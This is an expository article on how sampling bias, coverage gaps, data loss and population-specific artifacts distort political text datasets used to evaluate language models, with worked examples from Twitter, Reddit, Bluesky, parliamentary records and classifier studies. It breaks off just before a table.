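# Sampling bias and population-specific artifacts in political text datasets used to evaluate language models

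## What political text datasets sample and what they test

Sampling bias and population-specific artifacts are two sources of systematic error in the political texts that researchers use to test language models. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to any sequence of words. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use those probabilities to write their answers one word fragment at a time. Researchers test how a model behaves on political material by running it on an evaluation dataset, a collection of texts that often come with correct answers, and computing a score. The texts may be parliamentary speeches and motions, party programmes, news articles, social media posts or prompts about contested issues. Whoever publishes the score usually wants to draw conclusions about a much larger body of texts or people than the dataset holds, and these two sources of error can make those conclusions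 wrong.

### From target population to score

*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapted survey researchers' long-standing vocabulary for this problem to data from online platforms. Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a model recognises the political leaning of Americans' posts. The target population, meaning the people or texts that the result should describe, is every post about politics by an American. Nobody has a list of those, so the researcher works from a sampling frame, the list or source that supplies the texts. The accounts of members of Congress are a convenient one. Coverage is the share of the target population that the frame can reach, and here it is tiny. The researcher then draws a sample from the frame, has each text labelled, and scores the model by comparing its answers with the labels.

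Coverage error exists before anyone draws a sample. On many platforms, as Sen and colleagues note, a researcher can collect every post. Doing so removes sampling error but not the difference between the platform's users and everybody else. A sampling frame can also include texts that don't belong in it. In *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, Volf and Simko (2025) took a large existing set of news articles labelled left, centre or right and ran a second model that only decides whether a text is about politics. It classified just 33% of the articles as political. Volf and Simko looked at the rejected articles and found that most were indeed not political.

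Labels introduce measurement error. The easiest labels to obtain come with the text. In one dataset in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which consists of politicians' tweets before elections, the correct answer for each tweet is its author's party. This label is hard to dispute as a record of party membership but weaker as a label for the tweet, since a politician who thanks volunteers or warns of a flood may have written nothing that indicates a party. News datasets often give each article the rating that AllSides, an organisation that rates media bias, assigns to the whole outlet. Volf and Simko cite an earlier check in which the labels of individually labelled articles differed from the outlet's rating in only 3.11% of cases, so this shortcut adds little error, at least for the outlets in that check.

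Even the scoring step can drop texts. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o returned a correctly formatted answer for 21,389 of 22,265 texts from DDO, a collection of online debates. If the missing 4% came mostly from one political side, their absence would shift the comparison between sides.

### Four uses of political text

The same speech or tweet can serve quite different tests, and the target population changes with the test.

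One use of these datasets is to test how well a model classifies the political leaning of a text. The target population is then the texts the classifier will process in use, such as the articles a news aggregator collects each day. Volf and Simko searched three public repositories for the word "politic" and found twelve datasets for this purpose, all in English and all about the United States. Seven contain news articles. Average text length ranges from 11 words, in a set of statements generated by GPT-4, to 1,084 words, in a set of articles. An existing classifier trained on the GPT-4 statements had an F1 score (which combines missed and false identifications) of 82 out of 100 on that dataset but 17 on the long articles, so neither score measures performance on political text in general. When researchers want to infer people's alignment from their posts, the target population is people,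 and a plain average over texts gives the most prolific writers the most weight.

A second use asks whether a model handles texts from different groups equally well. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured this with perplexity. For a text of *L* fragments, or tokens, a model computes the probability of each token given those before it; the product is the probability P of the whole text, and

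perplexity = 2^(−(log₂ P) / L).

Low perplexity means that a model can predict the text easily. Lerner and Yvon hold that a fair model should predict all parties' texts equally well. Across ten models and 37 languages, they found higher perplexity for far-right and nationalist parties than for social-democratic ones. Their criterion is disputable, because a party whose speakers favour rare words or unusual topics would look less predictable even to a model with no political slant. They also have evidence that the measure matters in practice, since among eight groups in the European Parliament, those with higher perplexity tended to get worse machine translations. The target population in such a test is everything each group writes or says. Lerner and Yvon sampled programmes and parliamentary speeches, and they warn that social media might give different results.

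Researchers also compare a model's output with human political speech or votes. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models predict votes and compared the predictions with parties' recorded votes. This comparison has two target populations. The first is the set of questions on which the comparison should hold. The motions that reach a vote are a selection from that set, shaped by what parties choose to put forward. The second is the parties' positions. Recorded votes stand in for these, although a coalition agreement can make a party vote against its own programme. In a study of wording, the second population would be each party's speeches.

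In the last use, which needs no human text, researchers give a model prompts about contested issues and score its replies. They often use the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with statements such as "Sex outside marriage is usually immoral". The target population is then the range of political questions that people might ask the model, in all the ways they might phrase them. Item selection, the choice of issues, motions or prompts for a test, takes the place of sampling texts. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US standards institute NIST, distinguish benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The two can differ widely for political prompts. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave models the Political Compass Test in 300 configurations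 that varied language, framing, instructions, answer format and the order of the options. Most models leaned libertarian-left on average, but instructions, language and answer format each changed the result significantly.

### Why more texts do not help

Random error arises because chance determines which texts are sampled. Another sample of the same size from the same frame would give a slightly different average, and quadrupling the number of texts halves the typical difference. Sampling bias is a systematic difference between the sample and the target population that arises because some texts were less likely to be included than others. Sen and colleagues use the term only for unequal chances within the frame. A broader definition that also covers texts outside the frame suits evaluation datasets better, because both problems distort the same reported number.

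Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the error of a sample average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

In Meng's formula, f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, and ρ is the correlation between a unit's value and its presence in the sample. Random selection keeps ρ close to zero. Without it, even a very small ρ can produce a large error. Meng estimated from a 2016 US election survey that ρ was about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump. Suppose that 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, report their preference with that ρ. Then √((1−f)/f) is about 10 and σ is about 0.5, so the estimate is off by about 0.005 × 10 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points, which is the typical error of a simple random sample of 400 people.

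Statisticians could measure this effect in surveys of Covid vaccination in the United States because official counts supplied the true figure. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, examined a Facebook survey with about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, with a margin of error too small to see on their chart. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, was off by 4.2 points at that time, and its intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Political text rarely comes with an official count. Nobody knows a model's true average score on all political posts, so ρ usually stays unknown, and having a large dataset doesn't help to estimate it.

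An artifact is a feature of the dataset that changes the score without reflecting what the test is meant to measure. For example, Volf and Simko observed that web scrapers differ in which parts of a page they keep, and that some pick up the title of the comment section. This line can raise or lower a classifier's score even though it has no political content. If it adds three points to the score of every text, the average is three points too high however many texts the dataset contains. The difference between the two political sides stays the same, because both averages rise equally. A population-specific artifact appears only, or more strongly, in one group's texts. If only the outlets on one side carry the extra line, the measured difference between the sides is off by three points.

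Tests of language models also contain random error that adding more texts does not reduce. Researchers often use only one prompt wording and one judge, a second model that grades the answers. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, breaks the variance of an average score into components. Adding texts reduces the component due to differences between texts, but reducing the components due to prompt wording and judges requires more wordings and more judges, respectively. In Messing's applications to safety and ideology, conventional standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

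### Splitting a party gap

A party gap is the difference between a model's average scores on texts or prompts from two parties or political sides. To see where it comes from, divide the texts into classes, such as long and short. Write pAₖ for the share of party A's texts that fall in class k and mAₖ for the model's score on those texts. Party A's average is the sum over classes of share times score:

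average for A = Σₖ pAₖ × mAₖ

The same holds for party B, and for any score that is itself an average over texts, such as accuracy. (F1 is not, so it does not split this way.) The gap then divides exactly into two parts:

gap = Σₖ (pAₖ − pBₖ) × (mAₖ + mBₖ)/2 + Σₖ (pAₖ + pBₖ)/2 × (mAₖ − mBₖ)

The first sum is the part due to different shares and is zero when both parties have the same mix of texts. The second is the part due to different treatment and is zero when the model scores both parties alike within every class. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this formula in 1955 to compare death rates between populations with different age structures. In *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) show that it is a special case of a regression method that economists have used since 1973 to study wage gaps. They also note that the formula needs only the shares and the class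 scores, so a reader can apply it to a published table without access to the texts.

Suppose a model classifies 90% of long texts correctly and 70% of short ones, whichever party wrote them. Party A's texts are 80% long and party B's are 30% long. The averages are

- party A: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86%
- party B: 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 70 = 76%

The gap is ten points. The part due to shares is (0.8 − 0.3) × 90 + (0.2 − 0.7) × 70 = 45 − 35 = 10, and the part due to treatment is zero. This is a composition effect, a gap in average scores that arises because the groups' texts differ in mix, even though the model treats similar texts the same. The term comes from the economists' method; *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) explains that the part due to treatment is called the structure effect. Such differences in length do occur. Lerner and Yvon found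 very different length distributions among parties in every language of their two main datasets.

With the same shares, a different mix can also hide unequal treatment or make it appear to favor the party it disadvantages. In the table, party B's scores stay at 90 and 70 while party A's fall.

| Party A's scores, long / short | Average A | Average B | Gap | Due to shares | Due to treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
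| 90 / 70 | 86 | 76 | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| 85 / 65 | 81 | 76 | +5 | +10 | −5 |
| 80 / 60 | 76 | 76 | 0 | +10 | −10 |

In the middle row the model does worse on party A's texts in both classes, and party A still comes out ahead.

Whether a composition effect counts as an error depends on whether the sample reflects the mix of texts each party actually writes. If party B's members write mostly short texts, the model does serve them worse, and a ten-point gap measures that accurately, though "bias against party B" would be the wrong explanation. If the sample happened to draw party B's texts from social media and party A's from parliament, the gap is an artifact of the dataset, and reweighting to the true shares of each text type would change it.

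Kitagawa's formula weights each class by the average of the two parties. One could equally calculate how party A's average would change if its texts had party B's mix, or the reverse, and the two results can differ in sign. Suppose the model scores 90 on party A's long texts and 70 on its short ones, but 70 and 80 on party B's. With the shares as before, the averages are 86 and 77. The difference in shares contributes +10 points to the nine-point gap if calculated with party A's scores, but −5 with party B's. Kitagawa's formula gives the average, +2.5, which hides the difference in sign. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals in 139 subsets of intensive-care data on men and women. At least one of the two parts changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a pretrained neural network, although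 only 2 and 19 of these reversals, respectively, were significant at the 5% level. They recommend reporting both directions. For a political test with a handful of classes, a small table of each party's score in each class serves the same purpose.

The result also depends on the choice of classes. Splitting texts by length compares long texts with long texts, but if party A's long texts are budget speeches and party B's are attacks on opponents, the part attributed to treatment, which economists more carefully call "unexplained", will include the difference in topic.

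## Who and what public sources leave out

Kitagawa's formula takes each party's mix of texts as given, but that mix depends on the source. Every public source of political text leaves out part of the population, and a few of the people who appear usually write most of the material. Some of their texts also disappear before researchers can collect them.

### Who uses each platform, and who posts

Researchers have taken much of their political text from platforms that most people don't use. In Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025), a survey of 5,022 US adults, 71% said they ever use Facebook, 26% Reddit and 21% X (formerly Twitter). The shares for three newer networks were 8% for Threads, 4% for Bluesky and 3% for Truth Social. These figures include occasional users. In a separate survey early that year, only 10% of adults reported using X daily.

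Users also differ from other adults. About 40% of Americans with a college degree use Reddit, compared with 15% of those with no education beyond high school. In 2023, 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans used X, but by 2025 the shares were 19% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans.

The party balance has moved even further among posts than among users. In *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, Törnberg (2025) compared two waves of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and weighted respondents by how often they said they posted about politics. In 2020, Democratic voters' share of political posts on Twitter was about 45 percentage points higher than Republican voters' share. By 2024, Republicans had a modest lead, although Democratic voters still slightly outnumbered them among the platform's users. A random sample of political tweets would therefore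 lean heavily Democratic if drawn from 2020 and modestly Republican if drawn from 2024. The estimate is rough because Törnberg had to convert answers such as "multiple times per day" into counts capped at 20, which gives the most prolific accounts less weight than they would have in a real sample of posts.

A few prolific accounts can dominate a dataset. Hughes (2019), in *A small group of prolific users*, reported that 6% of US adults with public Twitter accounts wrote 73% of the tweets about national politics between June 2018 and June 2019. The median user wrote none. Of the prolific group, 55% called themselves very liberal or very conservative, compared with 28% of users who did not tweet about politics, so an average over tweets mostly describes people with unusually strong views. Pew Research Center's *Politics on Twitter* (2022) found that people aged 50 and over made up 24% of adult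 users but wrote 78% of political tweets. Both studies predate the changes at X, but Törnberg found that in 2024, as in 2020, the people who rated the two parties furthest apart posted about politics most often.

Reddit is similarly concentrated. In *Outgroup Animosity Has Risen*, Fulay and Roy (2023) studied about half a million users with at least ten comments each in political communities. The most active tenth wrote 52% of the negative comments about political groups and politicians. Some of the activity doesn't come from people. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) describes single accounts that posted around ten million comments a month. Reddit can also remove a whole community. When it banned r/TheDonald, a large forum for Trump supporters, hostile comments from the right-leaning users in Fulay and Roy's sample fell sharply, then rose again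 as other communities took its place. A sample from the months after the ban would make the same users look less hostile.

Bluesky makes its full stream of posts available to researchers, but its users don't evenly represent the political spectrum. Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues (2025), in *Politics and polarization on Bluesky*, recorded the stream from December 2024 to May 2025. They had a language model judge users' stances from up to ten posts each, and only spot-checked its labels. Of nearly a million users who discussed the Trump administration, the model classed 82% as opposing Trump and 1% as supporting him. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) instead used bias ratings of the websites that users linked to, and classed 75% of active link-sharers as left-leaning and 7% as right-leaning. By either measure, a random sample of Bluesky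 users contains few people on the right, so each of them strongly affects the score for that side. *PolitiSky24* (2025), a dataset of users' stances toward the main candidates in the 2024 presidential election, draws on this population.

### What happens to a post on the way to a benchmark

Collecting posts introduces further selection, which an invented example can illustrate. In October 2020, a retired bus driver in Ohio learns that the clinic in her town is closing. She replies to a friend on Twitter, "Forty miles to a doctor now. Remember that in November." Most readers at the time would have recognised her post as political, and it belongs to the target population of any benchmark that claims to cover Americans' political posts.

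Public sources leave out political messages that people write in group chats or from private accounts. Posts from public accounts enter Twitter's full stream, but few researchers could afford access to it, so most used free feeds. One feed delivered a random 1% of all tweets. Another delivered tweets that matched a list of keywords, accounts or places, up to a ceiling of 1% of all tweets at that moment. When matching tweets exceeded that ceiling, Twitter chose which ones to send and did not disclose how.

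Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues (2013), in *Is the Sample Good Enough?*, ran the same query about Syria on Twitter's filtered feed and on the full stream for four weeks. The feed delivered 528,592 tweets and the full stream 1,280,344. On an average day the feed covered 43.5% of the matching tweets, and coverage fell on days with more activity on the topic. To find out whether the missing tweets were a random subset, they also drew random samples of the same size from the full stream. The random samples ranked the ten most frequent hashtags much as the full stream did. The feed's ranking did not match consistently, and on some days it was negatively correlated with the full stream's.

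*When is it Biased?* (2014) found that the unfiltered 1% feed, by contrast, behaved like a true random sample. But the feed is small, and would have delivered only about 12,800 tweets on the Syria query. Because it samples tweets rather than people, it also reproduces the dominance of prolific accounts.

The bus driver's reply has a one-in-100 chance of appearing in the random feed. It cannot appear in the filtered feed if the query consists of political names and hashtags, because it contains none. Many other political posts also lack such terms. Pew Research Center counted 13% of US adults' tweets as political in 2018–19, using a strict definition that relied on keywords for national politics. For 2020–21, it broadened the definition to include local politics and social issues and used a classifier trained on tweets that people had labelled, and the share was 33%. Pew links the higher figure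 to the change of definition, although an election and a pandemic probably contributed too.

Keyword filters can discard most of a collection. Fulay and Roy began with almost a billion tweets and 1.5 billion Reddit comments and kept those that mentioned one of 215 political groups or politicians, which left 67 million tweets and 30 million comments. They also dropped any text that mentioned both a left-leaning and a right-leaning name, so that they could tell whom the writer was talking about. This was sensible for their purpose, but a benchmark built the same way would contain no posts that compare candidates from opposing sides. The choice of hashtag can also bias a sample, because a campaign's slogan collects mostly posts by its supporters, while the candidate's name also collects posts by opponents.

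Some researchers choose posts by account instead of by keyword. For their group of ordinary partisans, Fulay and Roy kept only Twitter users who followed at least ten politicians. This excludes anyone who follows only friends and a baseball team. The equivalent on Facebook is to collect posts from pages about politics. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) found that only 13.6% of posts on non-political pages were political, but there were so many of these pages that they supplied 30.8% of all political posts. News outlets supplied another 43.7%, so a researcher who collected only from explicitly political pages would have reached at most about a quarter of political posts.

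A post that enters a dataset may still be missing when other researchers reuse the dataset. Platforms often forbid researchers to share the texts themselves, so many publish only lists of identification numbers, and anyone who reuses the dataset must request each post again. By then the user may have deleted the post, or the platform may have suspended the account. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (Elmas, 2023) measured this loss with an archive that had stored tweets from Twitter's random 1% feed as they appeared. In October 2021, Elmas requested 3.48 million tweets from 2020 again and received 61% of them. For tweets about the QAnon conspiracy theory, the share was 15%, because Twitter had suspended some 70,000 accounts that promoted it. Suspensions caused most of the losses, and on the controversial topics, the remaining tweets leaned further toward the Democrats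 than the originals had.

Uneven deletion can by itself create a gap between parties in a model's measured accuracy. Suppose that each party writes 1,000 posts, of which 300 are abusive, and that a model correctly classifies 60% of abusive posts and 80% of the others. Its accuracy is 74% for both parties. If suspensions then remove 200 of one party's abusive posts, accuracy for that party rises to (100 × 60 + 700 × 80) / 800, or 77.5%. The model now appears to favour that party by 3.5 percentage points, although its accuracy on each type of post is the same for both parties.

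Since 2023, researchers may be unable to request posts at all. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Twitter ended free access for academics that year and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, its widely used transparency tool, in 2024. Older archives are also incomplete; Elmas cites earlier work that found critical gaps in a widely used collection of Reddit data. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers access to public data. After a fine in December 2025, X agreed to provide this access free of charge to eligible researchers. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months from July 2026 to carry out its plan.

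Even this kind of access can be far from complete. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) set up one artificial account on Instagram during the 2024 US election and one on TikTok during the 2025 German election. They recorded more than 4,000 posts that the platforms recommended to these accounts, then looked for the same posts through the official research interfaces. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that Meta only made posts available from accounts above a follower threshold, and that this rule alone excluded 49.35% of the Instagram posts. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became inaccessible within weeks, and the rate roughly doubled for political content. These percentages describe only one feed per platform, and both companies have since changed their rules, but a follower threshold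 works against people like the bus driver in any feed.

Researchers usually clean a collection before they use it, which removes more posts. For their analysis of topics, Salloum and colleagues kept only English posts of at least five characters that somebody had reposted, which left 44 million of about a billion. This filter excludes most replies to friends, since they are rarely reposted. The remaining posts also need labels. If a benchmark requires the author's political side, researchers have to infer it, often from which politicians the author follows. Elmas could score only 15% of the tweets in the 2020 sample this way.

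Of every 100,000 tweets posted in 2020, about 1,000 are in the archive of the random feed. About 610 of these were still available in October 2021, and about 90 of those have a score, if availability is unrelated to having one. The random feed leaves out by far the most tweets, but it does so by chance, which only reduces precision. Deletion and missing scores together remove fewer than 1,000 tweets, but both depend on who wrote the tweet, so they can produce the correlation ρ in Meng's formula, which a larger sample does not remove.

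### Whose words survive in parliamentary records

Parliaments publish their debates in full and keep them for decades, so researchers don't lose text to suspended accounts. Selection happens before the debates are recorded, because only members and a few invited guests can speak, and they compete for limited speaking time.

Party leaders strongly influence who gets those minutes. In the US House of Representatives, a major bill typically gets an hour of general debate, divided between two managers, one from each party, who allot minutes to their colleagues. The European Parliament divides part of the time equally among its political groups and part in proportion to their size, and each group picks its speakers. In the British House of Commons, the Speaker calls members, but ministers and their opposition counterparts open and close the main debates. A plain average over a party's speeches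 therefore gives most weight to its leaders and to its specialists on the bills that reached the floor.

Records of parliamentary speech may leave out dissenters altogether. The political scientists Sven-Oliver Proksch and Jonathan Slapin have argued that party leaders keep rebels from speaking in countries where voters choose between party lists, since a divided party looks bad to voters, but let them speak where members depend on a personal vote in their own district. If they are right, a party in a list system will look more united in the record than an equally divided party whose members depend on personal votes. Its speeches may then be easier for a model to classify simply because the dissenting ones are missing.

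Legislative records are also edited. The editors of Hansard, the British record, leave out repetitions and correct obvious mistakes. The US Congressional Record also contains words that nobody spoke. Members of the House routinely ask permission to "revise and extend" their remarks. Since 1995 House rules have allowed only technical, grammatical and typographical corrections to what a member said, but members can still add material. A section called Extensions of Remarks holds tributes to constituents, statements on missed votes, and newspaper articles. Senators can insert statements too. The House can also order unparliamentary language removed, which takes out some of the most hostile passages.

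Readers of the printed Congressional Record can usually tell inserted text from speech, because the House sets it in a different typeface and the Senate marks it with a bullet. A plain-text copy loses the typeface, so a researcher who assigns each passage to the member named above it will treat an inserted newspaper editorial as a Republican's or Democrat's own speech. Prepared text also differs from improvised speech in ways that affect measures such as perplexity. If one party's members insert more prepared text than the other's, the difference in editing becomes a population-specific artifact.

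### Party programmes, news sites and chatbot logs

A party programme represents the party as an organisation. A committee drafts it, factions bargain over it, and the leadership usually has the last word, so the views of members who lost the argument are left out. The Manifesto Project, the largest international collection, generally covers only parties that won seats in the national parliament. Even large parties can lack a new programme for an election. In 2020 the Republican National Convention kept its 2016 platform instead of adopting a new one. A researcher who wants American programmes from 2020 must either compare a new Democratic text with a four-year-old Republican one or leave the Republicans out.

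News sites publish the words of journalists, columnists and the people they choose to quote. Large outlets supply most of the articles in a typical collection, and they often carry the same agency report with small changes, so a dataset can contain many near-copies of one text. Paywalls and bans on automated downloading exclude some outlets entirely, and outlets that charge readers may differ politically from free ones. Datasets that take their labels from ratings of outlets also exclude unrated outlets. Small local papers are the most likely to be excluded this way, which removes much of the coverage of town councils and clinic closures.

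For tests that use prompts, the target population is what people actually ask chatbots, and conversation logs come closest to it. The companies that run the most popular chatbots keep most of their logs private, and public collections come from people who agreed to share. For WildChat, researchers offered free access to OpenAI's models through a site popular with AI developers, in return for permission to publish the conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes largely from a website where visitors compare chatbots. People who find such sites are probably more technical than the average user and more inclined to test a model's limits, and someone with a private worry about immigration papers or a union vote has good reason to ask elsewhere. The open version of WildChat also leaves out personal details and conversations that an automatic filter flagged as toxic, so the angriest political questions are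 among the most likely to be missing.

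## Politicians as stand-ins for ordinary citizens

Researchers who build labelled datasets often skew them even further towards politicians and committed partisans, because they need texts whose political leaning they already know to test a classifier. They can quickly look up a senator's party on an official website, but to learn an ordinary citizen's leaning, they would have to ask her or guess from her posts.

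Surveying people about their ideology costs money. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017) paid 3,938 American Twitter users three dollars each, a total of almost $12,000, to answer a survey that included a question about ideology. For comparison, they labelled another 13,651 users based on which politicians those users followed. A user counted as liberal if they followed four liberal politicians, including Joe Biden, and none of four conservatives, including Ted Cruz. Users who did the reverse counted as conservative.

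Other researchers have avoided manual labeling by using profiles that name a party, online directories of party supporters and partisan hashtags. These sources include only people who express their support publicly. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 5% of people clearly state their political preference online. Here, the quantity averaged in Meng's formula is whether the classifier labels a user correctly. If public supporters are easier to classify than other people, this quantity correlates with presence in the dataset, and adding more public supporters does not reduce the error in the estimated accuracy.

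Researchers still often use labels that require no manual annotation. *In-Group Love, Out-Group Hate* (2024) draws on tweets from 8.7 million users. The researchers estimated ideology for about 94,000 of them, roughly 1%, from their interactions with politicians and pundits of known leaning. They then trained a language model to predict that ideology from the tweets of 80% of this group. A test on the other 20% would measure accuracy among people who engage with politicians and pundits, and would be weak evidence of accuracy for the remaining 99% of users. Some older methods also favoured frequent posters. *Inferring User Political Preferences from Streaming Communications* notes that earlier classifiers relied on thousands of tweets per author, more than most users write.

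### Accuracy for politicians, partisans and other users

By 2013, several papers had reported that software could infer Twitter users' political orientation with more than 90% accuracy, and one had reported 95%. Their test sets mixed politicians with people who had declared a party in a profile or a directory. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, asked how the same methods would perform on other users. One of the two had co-written an earlier paper with such a result, and they admit that they too had assumed the figures held for users in general.

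Cohen and Ruths built three groups of American users and collected up to 1,000 recent tweets from each person. The politicians were state governors, senators and members of the House of Representatives. To find self-declared partisans, they searched profiles for the words "Republican", "Democrat", "conservative" and "liberal", then read each profile to remove people who had written something like "Can't stand liberals!"

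The third group, which Cohen and Ruths called politically modest, was much harder to build. They started with 10,000 users whose profiles mentioned no party and no partisan hashtag. Most of these users never tweeted about politics, and reading 1,000 tweets per person to find the few who did was impractical. Cohen and Ruths needed a way to pick out political tweets without favouring users who were easy to classify. They took the hashtags that politicians had used at least 50 times and removed any that one party had used far more than the other, which left hashtags that were political but neutral. They then sampled up to ten tweets with these hashtags from each user and dropped users who had none.

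Five paid online workers then judged each of 1,500 users as Republican, Democrat or unknown. Cohen and Ruths kept a user only if at least three workers agreed on a party. Their table of datasets lists 262 such users, though the running text gives 327. The judgements were cheap, at ten cents for every 25 users, but the full selection process removed about 97% of the original accounts.

For the main test, Cohen and Ruths used a support vector machine, a standard method that predates large language models. Its inputs were words, hashtags, mentions and figures such as follower counts. They trained and tested it separately within each group, using different users for training and testing. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts of Republicans and Democrats.

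| Group | Users | Accuracy | Accuracy of always naming the larger party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 397 | 91% | 51% |
| Self-declared partisans | 1,837 | 84% | 53% |
| Modest users | 262 | 68% | 60% |

The abstract gives "barely 65%" for modest users, slightly below the figure in the results. With either figure, the drop is larger than it looks, because Democrats made up 60% of the modest group and answering "Democrat" every time would have been right for 60% of users. The classifier beat this rule by 40 points for politicians but by only eight for modest users, and with 262 people, random error alone is about three points.

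In Cohen and Ruths's data, strongly partisan hashtags appeared in 44% of politicians' tweets, 32% of partisans' and 24% of modest users'. The two parties' topics overlapped by 37% among politicians and 61% among modest users. The hashtag #obamacare ranked fifth among politicians and 4,113th among modest users.

A dataset that pools the politicians and the self-declared partisans would yield an accuracy of (397 × 91 + 1,837 × 84) / 2,234, or about 85%. If 5% of users who discuss politics declare a side and the other 95% resemble the modest group, accuracy across all these users would be 0.05 × 84 + 0.95 × 68, or about 69%. The pooled dataset would then overstate accuracy by about 16 points, even if every label in it were correct.

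Even 69% is probably too high for ordinary users in general. The modest group includes only people who used a political hashtag and whose leaning several workers could agree on after reading ten tweets. The bus driver would not have qualified, because her post about the clinic has no hashtag. The workers' judgements may also be wrong, since nobody asked the users about their politics.

Cohen and Ruths also tested classifiers on groups they weren't trained on, and report in their introduction that one trained on politicians was only 11% accurate on modest users. With two possible answers, a useless classifier is right about half the time, so failure to transfer alone doesn't explain this result. A classifier that is wrong 89% of the time has found a strong pattern but reversed the labels. Swapping its answers would give 89% accuracy, higher than the 68% from training on modest users themselves.

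The 11% is probably left over from the first online version of the paper. According to an erratum on the last page, the table of transfer results in that version contained wrong values, and the current values are correct. The corrected table has no 11%. Its figure for the move from politicians to modest users is 66% if the rows are the training groups and 54% if the columns are, and the caption does not make clear which. A remark in the text that the transferred classifiers did worse than chance is probably also left over. On the corrected figures, training on politicians gives a poor but ordinary result, within about six points of always answering "Democrat".

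### Talking about politics and holding strong views

Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues replaced the online workers' guesses, the weakest part of the 2013 study, with participants' own placements on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. They left out 399 people who chose "apathetic" or "other". They downloaded up to 3,200 tweets from each participant and trained classifiers to separate matching groups on the two sides, such as moderate conservatives from moderate liberals.

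They measured performance with AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen liberal as more liberal than a randomly chosen conservative. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't rise merely because one side is larger.

With political words as the only input, AUC was 0.97 for people labelled by the politicians they followed. For survey participants, it was 0.79 between the very conservative and the very liberal, 0.68 between conservatives and liberals, and 0.59 between moderate conservatives and moderate liberals. The survey sample's skew in age and sex (the average age was 31, and about two-thirds of participants were women) could hardly explain the gap between 0.97 and 0.59.

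Much of that distance has to do with how often people mention politics. Among users labelled by whom they followed, political terms made up 2.6% of conservatives' words and 2.95% of liberals' words. Among survey participants, the share was 0.76% for those who called themselves very liberal or very conservative and 0.36% for those in the middle of the scale. The first group thus used political terms more than three times as often as survey participants at either end of the scale. A dataset of users labelled by whom they followed differs from the population in political engagement even after a researcher matches it on ideology.

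The choice of test users affected scores more than the choice of training users. When Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues trained a classifier on the political words of moderates, it reached an AUC of only 0.59 on other moderates but 0.89 on the followers of politicians. Training on those followers gave 0.63 on moderates, slightly better than training on moderates themselves. A high score on engaged users can therefore reflect an easy test rather than a good classifier. Training on politicians' followers no longer helped with moderates when the input was groups of related words on all subjects instead of political words.

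Politicians also differ from citizens in their views, though they are not always more extreme. Peralta, Ramaciotti and colleagues (2024), in *Multidimensional political polarization in online social networks*, placed 813 French members of parliament and 230,254 of their Twitter followers on four scales: left to right, nationalism, attitude to the European Union and hostility to elites. They estimated positions from who follows whom and matched the scales to experts' ratings of the parties. The politicians occupied a narrower range than their followers, who held the most extreme positions. The difference was clearest for hostility to elites.

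Some of this contrast arises because a group almost 300 times as large will contain more unusual people. The sample is also unrepresentative of the general public, because every user in it followed at least three members of parliament. Still, when Peralta and colleagues divided the users into four communities, one had no counterpart among the politicians. Its members mostly followed centrist politicians but were strongly hostile to elites. Free labels based on which politicians people follow would mark them as centrists, and a dataset of politicians would contain nobody like them.

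Politicians use political terms heavily, which makes a classifier look more accurate than it would be on citizens' posts. They also hold a narrower range of views than citizens do, so some combinations of opinion never appear in the test, and the score doesn't measure how well the classifier handles them.

### What the labels mean in each source

A classifier can also fail on new texts because the label has changed meaning. In a dataset of speeches, "conservative" may mean that a Republican spoke, while in a dataset of articles it means that a conservative website published the text. In *The Perils of Classifying Political Orientation From Text*, Yan, Lavoie and Das tested whether such labels are interchangeable.

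Yan and colleagues assembled three American collections. One held speeches from the Congressional Record, labelled by the speaker's party. Another held articles from Salon, a left-leaning website, and Townhall, a right-leaning one. The third held political entries from Conservapedia, a conservative online encyclopedia written by volunteers, and RationalWiki, another volunteer-written encyclopedia that began as a liberal response to it. They trained and tested only on texts from the same year, so that changes in the news would not distort the comparison. The table shows AUC for their basic classifier, which counts pairs of neighbouring words.

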